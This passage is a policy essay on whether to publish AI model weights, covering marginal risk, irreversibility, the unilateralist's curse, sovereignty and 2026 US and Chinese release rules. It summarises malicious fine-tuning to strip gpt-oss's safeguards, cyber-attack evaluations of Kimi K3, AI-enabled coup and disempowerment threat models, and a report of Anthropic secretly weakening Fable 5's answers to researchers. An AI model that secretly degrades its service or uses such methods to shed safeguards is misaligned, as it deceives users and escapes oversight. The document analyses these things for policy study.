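The lag between release dates is also different from the time defenders gain. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the benefits and drawbacks of open release, distinguishes that lag from the time attackers need to find a substitute and the time it takes to put an attack or a defence into use. A criminal who can jailbreak a hosted model doesn't have to wait for an open one, but a defender may have to if closed models refuse to help, as they did when Hugging Face investigated its intrusion. According to the paper, anyone who claims that withholding a model gains time should name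 the people affected, list what else each group could use, and say what protection will be ready and when.

If open and closed models reached the same abilities at the same time, other companies' hosted models would provide no advance warning. The developer of an open model would then have to host its own model to get that information, for longer than the two weeks Z.ai allowed for GLM-5.3.

### Marginal risk

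A dangerous ability in a new model matters less if people can already get the same help elsewhere. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that a release decision should depend on marginal risk, the risk that the release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible. If a library book explains a procedure as well as the model does, withholding the model does little for safety and deprives everyone of its benefits.

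Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step method for assessing marginal risk, which is the risk that publishing a model's weights would add. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the steps. The assessor specifies the threat, then establishes how great the risk already is without open models and how well existing defences cope with it. The assessor then gathers evidence of what publishing the weights would add, analyses how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies of open models had often disagreed because they covered different steps. For threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, they concluded that research was not yet good enough to establish the marginal risk. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models will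 add compared with closed ones.

Counting only the marginal risk can reverse the result of the two-period example. Suppose publishing a dangerous model causes only a share m of the loss of 150, because the rest would happen anyway. Publishing now is then worth 19 − 15m. Waiting is still worth 9, because a developer that waits never publishes a dangerous model. Publishing now is therefore better if m is below two thirds. If m is one half, for example, publishing now is worth 11.5.

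Existing models can reduce the benefits of a release as well as its harm. If similar open models already provide half of the benefits and would cause half of the harm, publishing now is worth 2 and waiting is worth 4.5, so waiting is again the better choice, as it was before other models were counted. A developer that says its model adds little risk because others like it exist should also say what the model adds for users. The argument favours publishing only if those other models reduce the harm by more than they reduce the benefits.

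The result also depends on what the assessor compares the model with. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, tested Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot published its weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American closed models. Those closed models also took complete control of the target program in about half of the 41 software tests, while Kimi K3 never did.

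For a criminal who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards, Kimi K3 should be compared with GLM-5.2, and it was clearly better at hacking. In one of ten attempts it completed the whole attack, although the simulated network had no active defenders. Kimi K3 appears to add no hacking ability beyond that of the best closed models, but the evaluators had switched off those models' safeguards. An ordinary customer would face those safeguards, while Kimi K3's own did not stop it from helping.

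Price matters as well as test scores, because an attacker with a fixed budget could make far more attempts with a much cheaper model. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's narrower tasks. On the tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, at the developers' advertised prices.

### Many small additions

Marginal risk can be low for each release and still add up. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than what is already available, nobody has a reason to stop, and eventually someone publishes a model that would have been unacceptable at the start.

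Suppose regulators allow any release that adds no more than 5% to the existing risk. After 20 releases that each add 5%, the risk is 1.05^20, or about 2.65, times what it was. Every assessor followed the rule, but each compared the new model with a baseline that earlier releases had already raised.

The 2025 report proposes first agreeing on a fixed level of risk that society will tolerate, then judging marginal risk against it. This is a good approach in principle, but irreversibility makes it harder to apply. If hosted models together exceeded the limit, their owners could withdraw some of them. Models with published weights stay in use, so blocking the next release only keeps the total risk from rising further. The developer of the blocked model could also fairly object to being held back because of risks that others created.

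A limit for open-weight models therefore has to apply before the total nears the level society will not accept. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend that, for individual models, the test thresholds for extra caution be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because closed models' safeguards and restricted access can reduce some of the risk.

### When any one developer can publish

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, brought in a dozen or two rabbits from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and had not. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to show what can happen when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. The decision falls to the most optimistic member, who is also the most likely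 to be wrong.

If N developers each have a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each wrongly judges its own to be safe with probability p, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N, assuming their errors are independent. If p is 0.1, this chance is 27% with three developers, 65% with ten, and 88% with twenty, even if every developer wants what is best for the public.

The curse also affects reversible decisions, but it does less damage there. If one of the ten developers mistakenly hosts a dangerous model, the other nine can point out the danger and the developer can withdraw the model. If the developer publishes the weights instead, it cannot get them back even if the others later persuade it that the model is dangerous.

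Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position share their evidence, defer to the group's decision, or become more cautious on their own. A developer that chooses to be more cautious should ask what it would believe if every other developer with a similar model had decided against publishing, because its own decision matters only in that case. In one version of their model, where the typical error in anyone's estimate is 1 unit, each developer should publish only if it estimates the net benefit at more than 0.54 units when there are two developers, or more than 1 unit when there are four.

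The 65% figure depends heavily on the assumption that developers make mistakes independently, but developers read the same research and often run the same tests. If all ten relied on one test that had a 10% chance of missing the danger, the chance of a mistaken release would be 10%, though all ten might publish if the test missed it. The real figure is probably between 10% and 65%.

Judging a release by its marginal risk can make the unilateralist's curse worse. Once one developer has published a dangerous model, the others can truthfully say that publishing theirs would add less harm than before. A developer may also publish because it expects a rival to do so soon. If several developers reason this way, they may publish models that none of them would have published alone.

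A forum post called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who ignored the majority have often done a great deal of good. It cites Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who pioneered hand disinfection, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. Bostrom and colleagues accept that following the majority might not have made history go better overall. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most people with the same access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. They say past societies may have had too little independent action for other reasons, and the curse may have partly made up for it.

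The objection is a good reason not to treat agreement among developers as proof that they are right, but it is a weaker defence of publishing dangerous weights. Other doctors could test Semmelweis's claims and would have dropped them if they had been false, whereas published weights, like Austin's rabbits, multiply and nobody can collect them again. The curse can also work in reverse. If every member of a group can block a step, the most pessimistic one decides and too little happens, which matters for any system of public review.

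### When waiting is irreversible too

Waiting can close off choices as well as keep them open. The OECD, an international economic organisation, notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the harm it is meant to prevent. Climate change is the standard example. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so a government that waits for better evidence before cutting emissions is also making an irreversible decision. In most realistic versions of the calculation, acting early is better than waiting.

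Withholding weights can also cause permanent losses. If an open model would have helped a clinic without reliable internet diagnose a patient this year, publishing it next year is too late for that patient. Pindyck notes that a company sometimes has to invest quickly to keep a competitor out of the market. AI developers can face similar pressure, because the tools of companies that publish weights often become industry standards, as the 2025 report observes of Meta's Llama. If a developer waits a year to publish, potential users may have already built on another model.

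Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, applies this argument to countries. Most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Hedlin argues that if the United States stopped publishing open-weight models, less safe ones would spread instead. American developers would also lose the chance to pass on better safeguards through their releases, and the government would have less credibility when negotiating safety standards with China.

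This argument is strong against a permanent American ban on open weights but less convincing against a delay of a few months, during which a developer could improve the safeguards that Hedlin wants to spread. Still, a few months can be a large part of a model's useful life. If a better open model replaces it a year after it was ready, a six-month delay removes half the time in which people would have chosen it.

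Suppose that waiting in the two-period example causes a further loss of D, which no later release can recover. Waiting is then worth 9 − D, and publishing now is better if D is more than 5. If the developer hosts the model in the meantime, the total is 19 − D, so publishing now is better only if D is more than 15. Hosting should also reduce D, because most people can use the model during the delay. The delay still harms those who need the weights, such as the clinic without internet access and researchers who study how models work internally.

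Another reason not to wait is that some facts may come to light only through a release. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and give the example of drilling for oil off California, where a company must drill a well to find out whether there is any oil. If the developer can learn only by publishing, the case for publishing something is stronger. How much it has to publish is a separate question, since an oil company can drill one exploratory well before developing the whole field.

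Developers can learn much of what they want to know before a release by measuring a model's abilities and trying to remove its safeguards on their own machines. It is harder to predict how thousands of strangers will use the weights, or how quickly defenders will benefit. A developer could publish a smaller, weaker model first and watch what people do with it. This would help the developer decide whether to publish the larger model, but the smaller one could not be withdrawn either.

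## Who holds control when nobody can withdraw a model

Publishing a model's weights changes who has power over its users, as well as how much harm the model might do. Supporters of open weights think publication protects people from companies and governments that might cut off their access. Critics think the public will sometimes need someone to be able to withdraw a model, which publication makes impossible. Others think much of the power passes to whoever supplies the chips, the cloud services and the next model.

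### Models that nobody can take away

*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity in June 2026, after a US order had led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5. He said that if others control your infrastructure, they can unplug it. The European Union gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside its borders, so foreign suppliers could cut off much of what it uses.

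The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) recalls earlier cases. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after an American executive order. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after the United States imposed sanctions on him in 2025.

Companies can also use this power on their own, and less visibly. In *Open platforms beat power plays*, Ng (2026) describes how Anthropic at first secretly weakened Fable 5's answers to people it detected doing research on language models. After complaints, Anthropic began telling users when it did this, but kept the restriction. Ng, who runs the education company DeepLearning.AI, thinks Anthropic used safety as a reason to hold back possible competitors.

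A copy of the weights protects its holder from both kinds of interference. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*, American startups have built on open models to get this control. The American order would not have affected a British hospital that was running an open-weight model on its own servers in June.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter of 24 July, opposes broad restrictions on open models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI later signed it. One of the letter's central arguments is that open weights let customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one provider, while relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". Scott Alexander makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, suggesting that if AI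 becomes central to the economy, open weights could decide whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

Governments outside the United States and China have similar hopes. Sharma notes that countries such as Malaysia describe Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control". The developers of Southeast Asia's leading regional models use both American and Chinese base models to avoid depending entirely on either country.

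Few of these governments expect to do without foreign technology. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop held five days after the suspension, concludes that they mainly want to be able to make their own choices. They will probably seek guaranteed access to foreign models and also keep a domestic fallback, which could be a modified open-weight model. A fallback is useful if it can keep the hospital running, even if it doesn't match the best closed model. A foreign government also has less to gain from cutting off a country that can switch to something nearly as good.

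Open weights protect users well against being cut off from a model, but they don't restrain what a powerful state does with its own models. Dario Amodei argued in a statement for Anthropic that the most dangerous model may be one that a Chinese company trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security ministry. A downloaded model would give a foreign citizen little protection against such a system.

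### Attackers and defenders

The signatories of the July letter concede that open weights carry real risks, but they think openness makes society safer. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models with comparable abilities. The more people can examine a model, the more of its faults they will find and fix, as happened with open-source software. Closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

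Amodei published his reply three days later. He agreed with much of the letter, including its claims that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition. But he rejected the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. His main example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon that could cause a pandemic, using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in a best case like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines.

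The signatories' argument works much better for software than for biology. A software company can copy a repair to millions of machines at almost no cost, and the same model that finds a flaw can help write the repair. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its intrusion shows that defenders can benefit, although slow repairs reduce the advantage. In biology, an attacker needs only one successful design, while defenders must develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Giving both sides the same model would not shorten most of those steps.

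Neither the letter nor Amodei's reply contains measurements that would settle the matter. Amodei wants to settle it with rigorous tests before release, as part of his call for mandatory testing. Such tests would not show how quickly defenders will protect themselves.

The Open Source Initiative argues that restrictions would not make Chinese models disappear, and would only make it harder for American researchers to examine models that everyone else could still use. This is a strong objection to banning weights that are already public. It doesn't apply to a developer deciding whether to publish a dangerous model, because nobody else has the model before its release.

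Alexander is neutral about open weights and would rather wait for a warning than press for a ban now. He notes that in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents, attacks by non-state groups have a median death toll of zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and he expects governments to ban open weights as soon as a small AI-assisted attack kills someone.

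But that ban would not remove the models already published, so Alexander's plan is safe only if the last model published before the warning is too weak to help with a much worse attack. He acknowledges that a small attack may not come in time, because bioterrorism is rare and AI is improving fast. The ban would also have to cover every country whose companies publish leading models, and most of those companies are now Chinese.

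### Decisions that later voters cannot reverse

Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns that a company controlling access to the most advanced AI can begin to see itself as governing the technology as well as building it. Konwinski accepts that many leaders of AI companies are thoughtful, but objects that "good intentions are not a governance system", and argues that democracy and open science both rest on a distrust of concentrated power.

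The same objection applies to a company that publishes a dangerous model. The company also makes a decision for everybody based on its own good intentions, and no later government can undo that decision.

A parliament can repeal a bad law, but once a model is published, it can only ban its use and punish people who break the ban. According to Toh and Jain, a government can ask before release whether a model is safe, but afterwards it has to ask whether anyone can still control what others do with it.

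The decision to release a model's weights binds many people who had no part in it. Some live in other countries, some are too young to vote, and some never use AI but could still catch an engineered virus. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that openly spreading very powerful systems "in perpetuity" could create an unstable world that nobody could control. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he wanted developers to open-source every model that does not carry such risks.

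British voters had no say over the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June. A defender of open weights can therefore argue that the public never had the power to withdraw models, so publishing the weights can't take it away. That was true in June, and it is a serious criticism of leaving the power to correct a model with its owner. But as long as a model has a host, a legislature can make the host answer to a court or a public agency, and countries can negotiate over how the host's government uses its power. Publishing the weights rules out those reforms for that model. British people also benefit if an American company shuts down a truly dangerous model, even though they didn't elect anyone involved.

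Scientists also publish discoveries that nobody can withdraw, and hardly anyone thinks the public should vote on them first. The comparison is fair for most open-weight models. One that translates documents or summarises letters binds later generations no more than a textbook does. But states keep some knowledge secret, such as detailed nuclear weapon designs, because one person's use of it could harm a great many others. The case for keeping the power to withdraw a model depends on how much harm the model could do, and it is weak for a model that could do very little.

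### Who supplies the chips, the cloud and the next model

People who have downloaded a model still need a computer to run it on, and will eventually want a better model. Sharma argues that much of the power then comes from their growing dependence on chips, cloud services, software, trained engineers and above all "the next release they don't have".

The Sovereign AI Index, a survey by the Washington research group Center for a New American Security, gives some idea of how many governments are in this position. One of its co-authors summarises the results in Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. As of January 2026, the index covered 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, and 50 of these projects were building language models. Of the 40 that disclosed their method, 17 were training from scratch, 19 were adapting an existing open-weight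 model, and 4 were doing both. So 23 of the 40, or 58%, built at least partly on somebody else's weights.

Some of the 23 used more than one base, which makes 36 uses in all. Five families of models account for 35 of them.

| Base model | Developer | Uses | Share of all 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta (United States) | 14 | 39% |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral (France) | 7 | 19% |
| Gemma | Google (United States) | 6 | 17% |
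| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | 5 | 14% |
| Whisper | OpenAI (United States) | 3 | 8% |

Meta may not publish its best models in future, which is a problem for the makers of projects built on Llama, including Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Greece's Krikri and Chile's Latam-GPT. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said after internal reviews of dangerous abilities that its newer model, Muse Spark, was not suitable for open release in its current form. Alibaba has also signalled a more closed approach. According to Sharma, Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of China's most advanced models, so a government could cut off the supply even if companies wanted to keep releasing them.

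A developer that publishes open weights has much less control over the projects built on them than a host has over its customers. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours. If Meta never publishes another model, ALLaM will keep working as well as it does now, and its makers will have months or years to find another base as it gradually falls behind. They can choose among several suppliers, or train from scratch as Switzerland and Spain have done. Of these 50 projects, 43 also publish their own weights or plan to, which adds to the supply.

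Training a leading model from scratch is beyond most countries. Nolan cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States and China together have about 90% of the world's AI computing power. James Landay, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Open weight models aren't enough*, says that open weights settle the question "Can I run this?" but not how to build the next model.

Chips also give the American government some influence over which open-weight models will exist. Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips to China and to crack down on smuggling. He argues that without American chips, Chinese companies cannot build models more powerful than American ones. Washington cannot withdraw a model once a Chinese company has published it, but it may be able to delay or weaken the next one by limiting the company's chips.

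Holding a model's weights can give a government little control. In 2025 Malaysia's government announced a "sovereign" AI service that ran DeepSeek's model on chips from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. It retracted the announcement within a day, under American pressure. Malaysia could have kept the weights for ever, but it still depended on China for the chips and had to worry about American displeasure.

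Sharma compares this to the spread of Chinese telecoms equipment. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit to build a national network, without the demands for economic reform that Western lenders made. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia became so dependent on its supplier that it had to split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some bargaining power. Something similar could happen with AI as Chinese companies design models and chips to work together. When DeepSeek released its latest model in the spring of 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day.

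For now, the dependence is easy to reverse, as Sharma acknowledges. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and a ministry can retrain its system on an American base model within a few months. Replacing a telephone network is much harder. The comparison with telephone networks is best read as a warning about what could happen if governments stop mixing suppliers, and it applies to American suppliers too. The French AI and Digital Council warns that hosting computers in France would not by itself prevent a cut-off of American services. A ministry that runs an open-weight model in an American company's Paris data centre can keep its own copy of the weights but may still lose access to the machines.

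Many of the companies that signed the July letter sell what people need to run open weights. Nvidia and AMD make chips, while Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave rent out computing power. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi thinks open models may well reduce the concentration of power, but that commercial interests largely drive the debate. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, has an interest on the other side. Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path* cites a Mozilla report that found open models do about a third of the work but receive only 4% of the money. Developers of open models therefore have good reason to earn their income from clouds or chips, as Alibaba does by using Qwen to attract cloud customers.

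### Sudden and gradual losses of power

The most extreme danger of central control is that a few people use it to take over a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that leaders with exclusive access to the most capable AI could seize power without the many soldiers and officials that coups have needed until now. They suggest, among other remedies, sharing those capabilities among several independent bodies. That could mean giving a legislature and the courts access to the same hosted model as the president, which would break the monopoly without publishing the weights.

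Publishing a model's weights would also break the monopoly, which would make it harder for the people at the top to seize control. But it would arm their rivals and anyone else who wanted to cause trouble, making it easier for small outside groups to attempt a coup. A forum post, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, argues that once open models can hack as well as Claude Mythos, a much smaller group will be able to disrupt a country's digital infrastructure. A group that attacks at the right moment may not need overwhelming force to take power.

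People could also lose most of their influence without anyone seizing it and without a sudden jump in what AI can do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and markets serve people reasonably well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does that work instead, the need disappears. Companies that keep humans in charge of decisions lose business to companies that don't, and states face the same pressure from rival states.

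The argument concerns AI in general, but it weakens the hope that spreading models widely will keep people in control. A thousand companies with their own copies compete as hard as three companies with hosted models, perhaps harder. Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits on what AI may decide or own, but warn that they work much less well unless most countries adopt them. A company that hosts a model can build these limits into its service for all customers, but anyone who holds published weights can remove them and gain an advantage over those who keep them.

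Centralising control doesn't solve the problem either. Kulveit and colleagues describe how using one part of society to correct another can shift the burden. If a government distributes the wealth that AI produces, citizens come to depend on the government, which no longer depends on their taxes. A state with sole control over the best models could gain similar power over its citizens.

### Which dangers dispersal reduces

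Dispersing control over a model helps protect people from abuse by any one party, because they can turn to somebody else. But it also makes it harder to end a fault or use that has to stop everywhere, since a single remaining holder can continue it.

Suppose each holder of a model independently has a 10% chance of behaving badly. If they all offer the model to the public, a user loses access only if every holder refuses to serve that user. But if the model can design a dangerous virus, one bad holder is enough to cause a disaster, as in the unilateralist's curse.

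| Holders | Chance that all refuse a user | Chance that at least one causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Almost all the protection against a cut-off comes from the first few holders, while the chance of a disaster keeps growing as the model spreads. Three hosts in different countries could give users much of the security they want from open weights, and the hosts could still withdraw the model together in an emergency. If each had a 99% chance of complying, there would be a 97% chance that all three would.

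The hosts would have to be independent of one another. Three American cloud companies would not qualify, because a single US government order could apply to all of them. The developer and its government would also have to trust a foreign host with the weights, and each extra host gives thieves another place to steal them. According to the Stanford memo, other countries are unlikely to trust American promises of access, so at least one host would probably have to be outside the US government's control. The arrangement also would not help a clinic without internet access or a company that wants to alter the model freely.

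Open weights remove the single point of control that worried the signatories of the July letter, but many holders can still have the same model. The 14 national projects that build on Llama could all share its faults. To avoid that, they would have to use base models that different developers trained in different ways.

If a model has no dangerous abilities, the main risk is that users will be cut off from it, and the case for publishing its weights is strong. Amodei himself calls such models "a public good". If a model could help someone start a pandemic, being able to stop it everywhere matters far more. Both concerns apply to a model that is very good at hacking. With a copy of such a model, a British hospital could have kept checking its systems for flaws in June, but a ransomware gang could have used the same files to break into them.

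## How release decisions are made now

The company that trained a model usually judges whether its weights are safe to publish. Governments in the United States and Europe ask some developers for tests and documents, but developers don't need their approval to release a model. China has proposed requiring a licence to publish the weights of its most advanced models, though it plans to grant most of those licences automatically.

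### OpenAI's decisions on GPT-2 and gpt-oss

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion weights, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a version with 124 million weights immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Before the full release, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of texts the models had written. The full model's texts scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, which anyone could already download. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to publish and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduates of Brown University had published their own model of the same size in August, so a longer delay would have achieved little.

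OpenAI did not publish another large language model's weights until 2025. That July, about a week before the planned release of gpt-oss, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it to allow more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". He gave no new date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, explained the extra care: "This one can't be deprecated." Companies routinely deprecate, or retire, hosted models they have replaced. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version on 5 August, about three and a half weeks after the postponement.

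OpenAI designed its main test on the assumption that somebody would remove the safeguards. Researchers led by Eric Wallace deliberately made a more harmful version of gpt-oss-120b, using a method they called malicious fine-tuning. They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests. To make it as dangerous as possible in biology, they then trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text.

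Even after this training, the model did worse overall than o3, OpenAI's leading hosted model at the time. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the model trailed o3 by only 1.2 percentage points, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

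The same paper reports only half of OpenAI's conclusion, that the release could add new biological capabilities. Wallace and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models could do in biology, but would not substantially advance it. This was a judgement of marginal risk, and the similar scores of the Chinese models support it. It is less reassuring about the future, because the researchers could attack the model only with the training methods of 2025, and anyone who kept a copy can try again with better ones.

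OpenAI also asked three outside parties to review the method: METR and SecureBio, two organisations that assess dangerous AI capabilities, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and according to OpenAI's documentation for the model, the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it added training data on fixing failed laboratory procedures and replaced an outdated virology test. The reviewers had no power to stop the release. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, concluded that the worsened model had not reached the High threshold, and the company decided to go ahead with the release.

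Many large developers have similar policies, which set out in advance what they will do if a model reaches a certain level of ability. At the highest levels, they may withhold the model. These policies depend on tests that can show whether a model has reached a given level. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic hosts that model, so it can still add safeguards, but a developer with the same doubt about an open-weight model has to resolve it before publishing the weights.

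### The 11 days before Kimi K3's weights came out

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The company called it the largest open-weight system yet built, according to *China* (2026), a note from the risk consultancy AKE. Independent evaluators ranked Kimi K3 third among all model families on several broad benchmarks.

Moonshot appears to have published nothing in those 11 days comparable to OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. It may have tested a worsened version privately, but outsiders cannot check the results. The best public evidence was the assessment by the British and American government institutes from a few days before the weights came out. It covered only cybersecurity, and neither institute had authority over Moonshot.

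Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the Chinese government can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means. Webster infers that officials did not consider the release of Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that any official examined the model before its release.

### American federal policy

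The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it. In a report that year, NTIA compared three approaches: restricting publication, monitoring models while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* says the government should not restrict weights "at this time", but should collect evidence, evaluate it, act on specific risks and keep the option of restricting certain classes of model later.

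In June 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* noted that government bodies in Britain and the United States recognise restricting release as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it. The US export rule of January 2025 would not have provided one, since it covered only closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce issues export controls on advanced computing chips*.

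President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 expressly rejected mandatory licensing of new models. In August the administration introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing the safety of frontier models before release. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the framework exempts open-weight models made by American companies, and that the White House had no plans to publish it. If OpenAI trained two equally capable models, then hosted one and published the weights of the other, the review would apply only to the hosted model, which OpenAI could withdraw. OpenAI could still ask for a review of the open-weight model.

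The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They include Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, which have all published open-weight models. The measures with announced deadlines concern the companies' internal controls and do not require anyone to approve individual releases. An auditor might examine how a company decides to publish weights, but it is unclear whether the accord requires that.

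An official who wanted to block an American release would have to use a different power. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, stopped foreign access to Claude Fable 5 with an export-control letter, and a successor could try sending one before a developer published its weights. The exemption for widely available software would be less of an obstacle then, because the files would not yet be public. No court has ruled on such an order.

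### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Under the law, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so it covers publishing weights. Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, must also publish their safety policy and summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks, including any role that outside evaluators played.

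The safety policy must explain how the company uses these assessments to decide whether to deploy a model. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to follow its own policy, but no state official has to approve the release. A developer that assesses the risk, describes it accurately and follows its policy can publish the model.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by forbidding developers to make a covered model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in the RAISE Act in 2025, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to SB 53. The amended law is due to take effect in January 2027.

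### China's draft export controls

Chinese officials discussed limits on open weights before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. In early July 2026, the commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the research group CNAS (2026). The Next Web's *China weighs export controls on its own AI models and chips* adds that the talks covered hosted and open-weight models, and that officials floated a tiered review under which the most advanced systems might never leave China. Officials had not yet made any decisions.

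Webster describes why the Chinese government might hesitate to restrict open releases. They have put Chinese technology into products around the world, helped start-ups attract investors and staff, and challenged the high prices of American companies. They also suit developers that have too few chips to serve many users while training their next model. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents using open models would lead to a ban, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely. He thinks officials would be more likely to act if the models threatened Chinese computer systems.

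On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) lists the draft's three criteria for large models. A model would be restricted if its training took at least 10^26 operations, if it had at least 2 trillion weights, or if it ranked among the world's ten best on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so a new model of that size would be restricted. GLM-5.3 has fewer than 2 trillion weights, but a model like it could still be restricted because of its ranking.

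The controls would not apply to models that are already public, because MOFCOM's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

China's draft export rules would cover new open-source releases of AI technology, but a commerce ministry spokesperson said these would qualify for automatic licensing, so companies could generally export as soon as they had filed (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). CNAS saw the draft as a possible shift away from China's support for open weights. The automatic licences suggest a smaller change for now, in which officials would be told of each release and could formally tighten the rules later.

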